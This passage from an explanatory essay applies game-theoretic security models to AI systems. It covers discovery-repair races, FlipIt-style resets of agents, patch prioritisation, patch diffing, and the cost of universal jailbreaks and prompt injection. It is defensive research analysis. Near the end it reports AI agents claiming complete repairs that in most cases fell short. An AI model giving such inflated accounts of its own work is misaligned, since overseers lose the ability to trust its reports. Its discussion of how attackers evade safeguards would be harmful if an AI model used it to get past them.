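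The probability stays the same because the defender spends on discovery until s = L/(2κθ), which doesn't depend on the price of repair. Faster repair makes an exploit less valuable, so the attacker searches less, and the defender can win the same share of races while spending less on discovery. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of what a new incident team has achieved, because it leaves out these savings.

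This holds only while the defender spends on both discovery and repair. Once the price of repair falls below about 1.69, the defender spends nothing on discovery and m stays at its starting value. Cheaper repair then also makes compromise less likely, and at a price of 1 the probability of compromise is about 25%.

Repair matters most when attacks cost little. In another of Majumdar and Chavan's experiments, discovery costs 0.6, repair costs 1.2, and the attacker's cost falls to an eighth of its usual value, so that θ = 32. The defender does best by spending only on repair, at a total cost of 4.10. A defender who could spend only on discovery would face a cost of 6.57.

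### Misjudging the attacker

All of these plans assume that the defender knows θ. Suppose the defender believes θ is 4 and buys m = μ = 2, which would deter every attack if θ were 4. If θ is actually 8, the attacker enters the race and has a 1 − √(4/8) ≈ 29% chance of compromising the system.

Small errors do much less damage. If θ is 10% higher than the defender thought, the compromise probability is about 5%. In the spam and deletion game, a 10% error in one payoff switched the attacker to a different target and raised the loss elevenfold. Here the attacker has only one target and adjusts its effort gradually.

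Majumdar and Chavan leave uncertain capabilities to future work, but their formulas show what a defender who has only a range for θ could do. Suppose both prices are 0.5 and the defender thinks θ is equally likely to be 4 or 8.

| Plan | m | μ | Total cost if θ = 4 | Total cost if θ = 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deter θ = 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.17 | 1.59 |
| Same product, more repair | 1.59 | 2.52 | 1.05 | 1.98 | 1.52 |
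| Deter θ = 8 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The middle plan has the lowest average cost of any combination of m and μ. It still deters the weaker attacker, because mμ is still 4. The stronger attacker still succeeds 29% of the time, but those compromises last 0.40 on average instead of 0.50. Repair is a better hedge than discovery in this case because it limits the damage when the defender has misjudged the attacker.

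A defender who plans for the worst case should use the highest θ in its range, since a higher θ never reduces the expected loss. But deterring θ = 8 costs 0.83 more than necessary if θ turns out to be 4, and saves only 0.34 otherwise.

The uncertainty matters much less to a defender who is not trying to deter attackers. With the earlier prices of 1.5 and 2, if θ is actually 8, the plan for θ = 4 costs 3.99 and the best plan costs 3.93. If θ has no upper limit, the defender should assume that the attacker always wins the race, buy no extra discovery, and set μ = √(L/η) = 2. This plan, like the maximin strategy in a security game, depends only on the defender's own losses and prices.

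### An attacker that grows with deployment

The value of θ can also change after the defender has made its plan. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines trading agents that read a common news feed. A language model can write a false story for less than a cent, and in a test on past market data, each agent that read such a story made about $16,000 of extra trades. The attacker's projected profit is only about $10 per agent, but reaching another agent costs the attacker nothing.

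If v grows in proportion to the number of agents while r and c stay the same, θ grows in proportion too. With a hundred times as many agents, mμ would have to be a hundred times as large to keep the compromise probability the same. The developer could achieve this, for instance, by making both discovery and repair ten times as fast. A developer whose product is growing quickly should therefore plan for the θ it expects next year.

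The defender can also try to lower θ. Halving it has the same effect on the compromise probability as doubling mμ. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) models spending on secure design before release, which raises the attacker's costs and reduces the defender's uncertainty about where the flaws are. Punishment would also raise the attacker's costs, but the defender has to know whom to punish. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) show that when the defender can only guess who attacked, one attacker's aggression encourages the others, because suspicion falls on the most aggressive attacker.

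### Whose losses count

The defender's loss L also affects the plan. If users bear half the harm and the developer counts only its own half, L falls from 8 to 4. At prices of 1.5 and 2, the developer then spends nothing on discovery and less on repair. The compromise probability rises from 33% to 45%, and expected compromise time rises from 0.20 to 0.37.

Private spending can also be too high. In *Cybersecurity and financial stability*, Anand, Duley and Gai (2026) model banks that must choose between protecting against an attack and holding the financial reserves to survive one. Banks spend too little on protection if a breach would ruin them through panicked withdrawals, and too much if it would ruin them through insolvency. Majumdar and Chavan's model has no such trade-off, because spending on discovery never reduces what the defender can spend on repair.

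### How the attacker pays

The attacker in the race pays for its whole search in advance. Majumdar and Chavan state this openly, but a great deal depends on it. Suppose the attacker instead pays c per unit of effort for each unit of time it searches, and stops when either side finds the flaw. Its expected payoff becomes

a(vr/μ − c)/(ra + m).

Whether this is positive doesn't depend on m, because each hour of searching costs the same and brings the same chance of a prize, however likely the defender is to end the race first. With v = 4 and r = c = 1, a defender with m = 10 and μ = 1 easily deters an attacker who pays in advance, but not one who pays by the hour. Deterring the second attacker takes μ of at least 4, whatever m is. If an attack is profitable, the attacker who pays by the hour searches as hard as it can.

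Some attackers train a model to write attacks and pay most of the cost before the first attempt, while others buy queries one at a time and can stop whenever the developer fixes the flaw. A developer worried mainly about the second kind should expect spending on discovery to help it find flaws before attackers do, but not to deter anyone from looking for them.

### More than one flaw

When a system has several flaws, the attacker needs to find only one. Suppose there are ten, the same effort can uncover any of them, and the defender finds each one at rate m. The first unit of effort is then worth ten times as much to the attacker, so deterrence requires mμ to be at least 10θ. Even if the defender faces the flaws one after another, a 1/3 chance of compromise from each gives a 98% chance of at least one compromise across all ten.

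Assuming a single flaw also makes the choice between testing methods look too easy. In the model, automated tests and human red teams both raise m, so the defender should buy whichever raises it more cheaply. If automated tests are cheaper but some flaws are visible only to people, a developer that followed this advice would never find those flaws.

Discovery and repair are harder to separate in practice than in the model. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that the red team has found but nobody has fixed, so m also depends on how long a patch takes. OpenAI announced its fix for the first Deep Research attack 77 days after Radware's report. If every patch took that long, m could not exceed one flaw per 77 days, even if the red team found each flaw immediately. Faster engineers would raise both m and μ, but the model has no single price for raising both.

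### Waiting times that are not exponential

The deterrence condition mμ ≥ θ applies to any pattern of discovery and repair times with averages of 1/m and 1/μ, not just the pattern assumed in its derivation. It therefore covers a developer that tests on a fixed schedule. Only the averages matter because, when the attacker makes very little effort, its chance of winning is approximately ra times the average time the defender takes. The formula for the compromise probability, however, changes with the pattern.

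The attacker's waiting time matters more. Suppose the attacker has to complete two steps, such as getting past a filter and then misleading the agent, and each step takes half of the average search time. A small effort then achieves almost nothing, and the attacker stays away once mμ reaches θ/2. This threshold is easier to reach, but a defender who falls just short of it faces a compromise probability of 25%, because the attacker makes either a serious effort or none. A small error about θ can therefore do a lot of damage, as in the security game.

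### What attackers can see

The attacker in the race knows m and μ beforehand, but a real attacker has to guess them. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) suggests that attackers can estimate a system's vulnerability by reconnaissance, but probing a chatbot doesn't show how quickly its developer would notice a theft.

Suppose the defender has bought m = μ = 2, which would deter the attacker with θ = 4 if it knew, but the attacker still believes both rates are 1. It is not deterred, so it makes its usual effort of 1 and wins with probability 1/3. Publishing repair times might help if attackers believed them. Ebel and Mitra point out that either side could also spread false estimates of what a breach is worth, but they leave the consequences open.

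### Attackers who ignore the cost

Some attackers don't weigh their effort against what they gain. A hobbyist who puts in one unit of effort for fun also wins 1/3 of the time against m = μ = 2, and will try again next month. Raising m to 4 reduces this to 1/5. Faster repair shortens the compromise but doesn't make it less likely, because the hobbyist's effort doesn't depend on how long the exploit will last.

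Ebel and Mitra suggest a worst-case analysis for irrational attackers but do not carry it out. Until someone does, a developer could treat deterrence as a benefit against thieves and judge its spending mainly by how well the system withstands a fixed amount of attacker effort. The pranksters in Google's sample of web pages are closer to the hobbyist than to the attacker in the model.

### Putting numbers on θ

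Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative. Measuring θ would require knowing the value of an exploit and the cost of a search, and published attack success rates include neither. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual rate counts a success on the first query the same as one on the last. The paper's own measure deducts at most 20% for a slow success, which helps to rank attacks but does not give their cost.

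*TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the success rate. If an attack uses 50 queries per request and succeeds 20% of the time, each success takes an average of 250 queries. If a defence raises the effort to 100 queries and lowers the success rate to 5%, each success takes 2,000 queries, eight times as many. A developer can use this ratio to estimate how far a defence lowers θ, as long as the attacker doesn't change its method.

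*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates, in dollars, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on a fixed share of the requests in an area of harm. Its attacker works through a pool of candidate jailbreaks, screening each one cheaply. For some models and areas, no candidate worked. In those cases, the paper estimates with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

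Suppose, for example, that an attacker pays $14,200 in advance for a search that takes a month on average, and that a working jailbreak earns $28,400 a month. Then θ is 2, with time measured in months. A developer that finds and fixes such flaws within a month on average could deter the attacker by repairing a compromise in about 15 days. If the jailbreak earned ten times as much, the developer would have a day and a half to make the repair.

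The $14,200 is a lower limit, so it gives an upper limit on θ for a given v, but only for an attacker with the same pool of candidates. An attacker with a better idea could pay much less. This attacker also buys its queries one at a time, so it may be the kind that discovery doesn't deter. The value of the jailbreak is still a guess, although it changed the deadline from 15 days to a day and a half.

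## Which flaw to patch first, and when

A developer that has set its repair budget still has to decide which flaw to patch first and when. Timing is hardest when an attacker may already control part of the system without the developer knowing.

### Taking back control on a schedule

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can make a move to take over the resource at any time, and neither learns who holds it except by moving. A player's payoff is the share of the time it holds the resource, minus the average cost of its moves per unit of time.

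Suppose the defender resets the resource every 10 days and the attacker returns every 20 days, and neither knows the other's timing. The attacker then returns in half of the defender's 10-day intervals. It is equally likely to arrive at any point in the interval, so it keeps control for 5 days on average before the next reset. Five days in every 20 is a quarter of the time. More generally, an attacker who moves no more often than the defender holds the resource for a share

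(defender's interval) / (2 × attacker's interval)

of the time. Resetting every 5 days would therefore cut the attacker's share to an eighth.

Frequent resets can also drive the attacker away. An attacker who doesn't know when the defender will reset keeps control for at most half the time between resets, on average, after each takeover. If the attacker needs 4 days of control to break even on a takeover, it loses on average by attacking a defender that resets more often than every 8 days.

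Moving first helps the defender here, as it did in the security game. Suppose each reset reduces the defender's payoff by as much as losing 1 day of control. If both players choose their intervals without seeing the other's, the formulas of van Dijk and colleagues give an equilibrium in which the defender resets every 8 days and the attacker returns every 32 days. The attacker holds the resource for an eighth of the time, and the defender's payoff is 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. A defender that publicly commits to a slightly shorter interval keeps the attacker out and gets almost 0.875.

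These results change if the attacker can find out when the resets happen. The table assumes that both players move every 10 days on average.

| Defender's resets | What the attacker learns | Attacker's share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly every 10 days | nothing | 50% |
| Exactly every 10 days | the time of the last reset, each time it moves | nearly 100% |
| At random, with the same chance every hour | the time of the last reset, each time it moves | 63% |
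| At random, with the same chance every hour | every reset, as it happens | nearly 100% |

If the defender resets on a fixed schedule, an attacker who learns the time of one reset can return just after each later one. Randomly timed resets prevent this, because knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next. In experiments by van Dijk and colleagues, the defender did even better by waiting a fixed time after each reset before starting the random wait.

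The last row is the most realistic for many AI systems. Van Dijk and colleagues note that an attacker with a stolen password can detect a reset just by trying to log in, and an attacker can test a jailbreak just as easily. Randomizing the timing of resets doesn't help against such an attacker. If a takeover costs the attacker as much as 4 days of control is worth, the defender has to reset more often than every 4 days on average to make it unprofitable.

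### Resetting a model and patching it

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to resetting passwords, replacing cryptographic keys and rebuilding virtual machines from clean copies. The developer of an AI agent can take much the same steps by replacing the agent's access keys, erasing its saved memory and restarting its workspace from a clean copy, which removes any instructions an attacker planted there.

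Reloading the same model does not fix a jailbreak, because the attacker can exploit the same weakness with the same prompt. Retraining, by contrast, is a patch. *Reducing Attack Surface by Learning Adversarial* (2022) treats patching as a change to the game's parameters that raises the cost of a takeover and lowers its chance of success.

Patching and resetting work best together. Suppose an attacker can retake an agent by resending an email, and the effort is worthwhile only if it gains more than 15 minutes of control on average. Even if the attacker knew nothing about the timing of resets, the defender would have to reset the agent more than twice an hour to make the attack not worthwhile. If a patch raises that threshold to 4 days, a weekly reset is enough.

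In one extension of the game, patching a machine doesn't remove an attacker who already got in through a previously unknown flaw, but reinstalling the software does. Retraining an agent after a successful injection can likewise leave the attacker in control, so the developer should also replace the keys the agent held and check its saved memory.

### Fast patches and broken patches

A reset restores a state that the developer has already tested, but a patch is new and may break something. Suppose an untested patch has a 30% chance of causing a failure that costs 100, and each day of testing halves that chance. If the open flaw does harm h per day, the expected cost of testing for t days is

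ht + 30/2^t.

With h = 1, the developer should test for four days before releasing the patch. With h = 5 it should test for two days, and with h = 25 it should release the patch at once. The right delay can also change during the tests. If somebody publishes the flaw on the second day and h jumps from 1 to 25, another day of testing adds a loss of 25 and prevents a loss of less than 4, so the developer should stop testing.

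Unlike crashes, wrongful refusals last as long as the patch does and are easy to miss. Engineers withdraw a patch when users report crashes, but a user who gets an unnecessary refusal may just go elsewhere. If a chatbot receives 10 million harmless requests a day and a new filter refuses 0.1% of them, that is 10,000 wrongful refusals a day. If the filter also stops 20 attacks a day that would have succeeded, it is worthwhile only if an average attack does more harm than 500 wrongful refusals.

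This comparison gets harder over time because attackers will probably give up an attack that the filter blocks. The log will then show the filter refusing thousands of harmless requests and stopping almost no attacks, but removing it might bring the attackers back. To find out whether the filter is still needed, the developer can have its red team try the old attack and variations on it against a copy of the system without the filter.

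A developer can also block the exact attack immediately, which causes few wrongful refusals, and spend longer on a patch for the whole family of attacks. The block stops only attackers who don't reword the attack, but it lowers h while the developer tests the broader patch.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough, and assumes that the developer trains away newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. This delay makes the safeguards hard to test fairly. A real attacker who finds a universal jailbreak may need only a few answers that day, because the rest of the plan takes time. A red-team member who had prepared many requests could get them all answered before the first patch, which would make daily patching look useless.

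The proposed remedy is to patch during the test every 24 hours or after N harmful answers, whichever comes first. N is the largest number of answers that a real attacker could benefit from in a day. If N is 20 and the test contains 200 requests, a jailbreak yields 20 answers instead of 200, provided the patch blocks it. The result therefore depends on a guess about what attackers want. An attacker who collects answers to sell could use all 200 on the first day.

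### Severity, likelihood and the cost of a patch

A team that works on one patch at a time minimizes total harm by ranking flaws by harm per day divided by days of work, and patching the highest first. The most harmful flaw does not always come first under this rule. Suppose flaw A does harm of 8 per day and takes 4 days to patch, a ratio of 2, while flaw B does harm of 3 per day and takes 1 day, a ratio of 3. Patching A first leaves A open for 4 days and B for 5, for a total harm of 32 + 15 = 47. Patching B first leaves B open for 1 day and A for 5, for a total of 3 + 40 = 43.

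The harm per day is hard to estimate, so companies often rely on published scores for software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it. Flaws with the same severity can have very different chances of being exploited. *VulRG* (2025) lists two flaws in web server software that both have a severity of 7.5, but EPSS gives one a 97% chance of exploitation and the other 0.5%. The method in *VulRG* ranks them 7th and 30th for patching.

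*CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) combines such scores with the value of the affected machine. It multiplies the machine's business value by the share of that value an attack would destroy and by the likelihood of an attack, then divides by the cost of the patch. This resembles the rule in the example, but uses the cost of the patch instead of the days of work.

A score for each flaw still leaves out how attackers combine flaws. A minor flaw on a mail server may be urgent if an attacker on that server can reach the customer database. A partially observable stochastic game can represent such combinations. Its state records which machines the attacker controls and which flaws the defender has patched. In each round both players act, the state changes partly by chance, and each player sees only some signs of the change. Each player therefore keeps a belief, which assigns a probability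 to every possible state.

For example, suppose the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that an attacker holds the mail server. An alarm goes off in 60% of cases if the attacker is there and in 5% if not. After an alarm, the probability rises to

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 57%.

The defender may now do best to patch the database behind the mail server, even if another machine has a flaw with a higher severity score.

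This flexibility makes the game much harder to solve. Ten machines, each patched or unpatched and held or not held, have 4¹⁰ possible states, or more than a million. Solving the game also requires payoffs for the attacker. Jiang and colleagues mainly assume a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains what the defender loses.

### Why replaying old attacks can pick the wrong rule

A developer that doesn't want to model the attacker could test each patching rule on past attacks and choose the rule that would have prevented the most harm. But the past attackers were responding to a different defence from the one being tested. Jiang and colleagues similarly criticise defence models that rely on historical data, because such models do not capture well how attackers adapt.

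Suppose the attacker values spam at 3 and deletion at 1, while the developer loses 1 from spam and 4 from deletion. Each monthly release brings one new flaw of each kind, and the developer has time to patch only one. Last month it patched the deletion flaw and logged 100 spam attacks.

| Rule | Loss when the developer replays last month's attacks | Loss when attackers see the new release and respond |
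|---|---|---|
| Patch the spam flaw | 0 | 400 |
| Patch the deletion flaw | 100 | 100 |

Replay favours the first rule because spam was last month's problem. Once the developer adopts that rule, attackers delete files instead.

Replay can still give the right answer if attackers don't expect the new rule. Suppose attackers prepare their attacks before they can test a release, and believe that a share q of developers patch spam first while the rest patch deletion first. The switching point is still 75%, so attackers keep sending spam while q is below that, and a developer that patches spam first loses nothing. Above 75%, attackers switch to deletion, and that developer loses 400.

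Refitting the rule to the newest attacks does not solve the problem. If attackers saw each release and responded, the two sides would cycle, as they can in self-play. The developer would lose 400 one month and 100 the next, an average of 250 a month, whereas it would lose only 100 a month if it always patched deletion. The reactive rules described earlier soften such swings by shifting effort a little at a time, but a developer that can finish only one patch per release cannot do this.

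A better test compares the rules after an attacker has responded to each one. To run it, the developer has to assume what the attacker wants. If the developer has no idea, it can choose the rule whose worst result is least bad, which here means patching the deletion flaw.

### Three patching rules against a simulated attacker

*VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026) tested three patching rules against an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. The simulated company has 100 machines in several zones, with its databases deepest inside. The flaws are real ones published in 2020, and each appears in the simulation on its publication date. The defender scans for flaws once a week and then patches them one at a time.

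One rule patches the flaws with the highest severity scores first, another starts with flaws on the most important machines, and the third starts with flaws on the most central machines in the network. The researchers modelled the attacker on two real hacking groups. The APT41 version tries to steal or destroy data on at least three database machines, while the APT28 version only has to knock three of them offline. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded in 100 simulated years, for two layouts of the network.

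| Rule | Patching effort | APT41, layered network | APT41, tree network | APT28, layered network | APT28, tree network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patching | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Severity | regular | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Severity | high | 83% | 72% | 94% | 90% |
| Centrality | regular | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Centrality | high | 92% | 81% | 99% | 95% |
| Importance | regular | 30% | 16% | 94% | 93% |
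| Importance | high | 3% | 0% | 81% | 57% |

Against APT41, patching important machines first with regular effort did far better than patching by severity with twice the effort. Even with low effort, patching important machines first held the attacker to 56% and 48%. The differences were much smaller against APT28, which needs only one successful action on each database machine.

The best rule, patching by importance, did worse than patching by severity on two common performance measures, speed and backlog. At regular effort against APT41, it took an average of 10 days per flaw and left 14 flaws waiting, compared with 7 days and 11 flaws when patching by severity. A manager who judged the team by either measure would have chosen to patch by severity, even though the attacker succeeded every time under that rule.

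However, the comparison favours the importance rule in one respect, because the simulation rewards the attacker more for actions on machines close to the sensitive data, which are the same machines the rule protects. Della Penna and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it realistic for groups that pursue a company's most valuable assets. It is less realistic for an attacker who wants to send spam from employees' computers. The result therefore supports protecting what the attacker wants, if the defender knows what that is.

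The attacker also learned its strategy in a network without a defender. It could react to patches during the simulation, but it never trained against any of the rules. An attacker that had trained against the importance rule might have found a way around it, so the simulation only partly corrects the error in replay.

### Patches that reveal the flaw

Releasing a patch can also help attackers. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the code that changed, work out what was wrong with it, and attack users who have not yet installed the patch. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Oracle's Gambit* that this used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

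One paper models how a laboratory should release an AI model that can both find and exploit flaws. The laboratory moves first and chooses how long defenders have the model before everyone else gets it. A defender and an attacker then race over several flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker has to either find the flaw and build an exploit, or build one from the released patch. Each step succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model.

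A simplified example shows why giving both sides the same model can hurt the defender. Suppose that with current models the defender takes 30 days to find a flaw and release a patch, and the attacker takes 40 days to find the flaw and exploit it. Users install the patch at a steady rate over the 30 days after its release. A new model makes both sides ten times as fast, but users install the patch no faster than before. Exposure is the sum of the daily shares of users who are unprotected while the attacker has a working exploit, so 10 days with half of users unprotected count as 5.

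| Who has the new model | Patch released | Exploit ready | Exposure in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | day 30 | day 40 | 6.7 |
| Both sides from the start | day 3 | day 4 | 14.0 |
| Defender 10 days before the attacker | day 3 | day 13 | 6.7 |
| Defender 30 days before the attacker | day 3 | day 31 | 0.1 |

If the patch and the exploit are released at the same time, hardly anybody has installed the patch yet, and exposure doubles. Releasing the patch 30 days before the exploit removes almost all of it.

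The head start helps less if the attacker learns from the patch. Suppose the old model can turn a released patch into an exploit in 5 days. The exploit is then ready on day 8 after either head start, and exposure is 10.4 days, the same as if the new model did not exist. The head start therefore only keeps the new model from increasing exposure. Faster installation would help more. If users took 15 days to install the patch instead of 30, exposure would fall to 3.3 days.

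In the full model, Landolt and colleagues also find that an early release to defenders gives the best result for both the defender and the laboratory across the range of abilities they consider, even though delay costs the laboratory money. They took their estimates of those abilities from a panel of language models, which is weaker evidence than measurements. Their game is zero-sum, which overstates the harm from an attacker who also cares about costs. It also lets each side see the other's progress, which makes the defender stronger than it really is.

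Early release has already happened. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release. This is good evidence that defenders can use a head start, although nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

### When the attacker reads the repair

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested what happens when an AI attacker can study a patch. They ran repeated contests over five programs whose flaws had no published solutions. One AI agent changed the code to fix a flaw, and another then attacked the new version. The attacker could read the patch and, where available, the original exploit. It won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the code.

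That figure, which makes repair look almost hopeless, counts more than successful attacks, because the attacker also won if the repaired program failed to build or stopped working properly. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in enough detail to establish what happened to the patch. In one of them, a test confirmed that the repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the repair and got past it.

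The rounds were not independent either. The agents and the state of the software carried over from one round to the next, so an attacker could reuse what it had learned and a defender could be stuck with its own earlier mistakes. One program supplied 49 of the 117 rounds and both of the defender's wins. The result is much weaker evidence than 115 losses in 117 independent rounds would be. The researchers also report no comparison with attackers who couldn't see the patch, so the result doesn't show how much seeing it helped.

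Another of their measurements comes closer to showing whether a patch closes a whole family of attacks. Among 524 periods in which the original exploit no longer worked, at least one other exploit succeeded in 92, or about 18%. Some of these periods included unfinished work, and they too came from shared sessions. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers could count only the exploits they tried.

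AI agents did much better when they only had to stop a known exploit. GPT-5.5 did so for 178 of 209 published memory flaws. The software was different, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, a developer that stopped testing once the known exploit was blocked would have no evidence about the next attack. The developer should not rely on the agent's own report either. On the unpublished flaws, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 scored cases, but 9 of those repairs fell short of full marks.

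### From software to model safeguards

These experiments on ranking rules, early release and repeated repair all concern ordinary software. Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ from ordinary software flaws in ways that affect when to patch and which flaw to patch first.

The delay in installing patches largely disappears when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because every user gets the new version at once. An attacker who works out the flaw from the patch can then use it only against customers of other companies whose models have the same weakness. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and attackers can keep the old one.

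Outsiders also have to compare versions of a hosted model by its answers, because they can't see its code. An attacker who saves a set of prompts and resends them after each update will see which requests the model has started to refuse. Releasing several changes together makes it harder to tell which patch caused which refusal. The lesson from the repair contests applies more directly to hosted models. After each patch, the developer should have a red team that knows what changed try to get past it.

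Published scores such as EPSS, which predicts the exploitation of catalogued software flaws, are poorly suited to jailbreaks. A developer would need its own record of attacks to make similar predictions for jailbreak families, and that record would have the same weakness as the log in the spam example.

Retraining also changes what the developer has to rank, because one training run can cover many families of attack and may weaken earlier patches, whereas a software team usually repairs flaws one by one. The order of repair then matters mainly for the temporary filters that protect users until the next trained version is ready. Suppose that version is due in 14 days and a filter takes 2 days to build. If a flaw does 3 units of harm per day, the filter can prevent at most 3 × 12 = 36 units, so it is worth building only if that benefit outweighs the engineers' time and the wrongful refusals.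 If the red team finds the same flaw 3 days before the release, the filter can prevent at most 3 units, and the developer may do better to use the time to test the new version.
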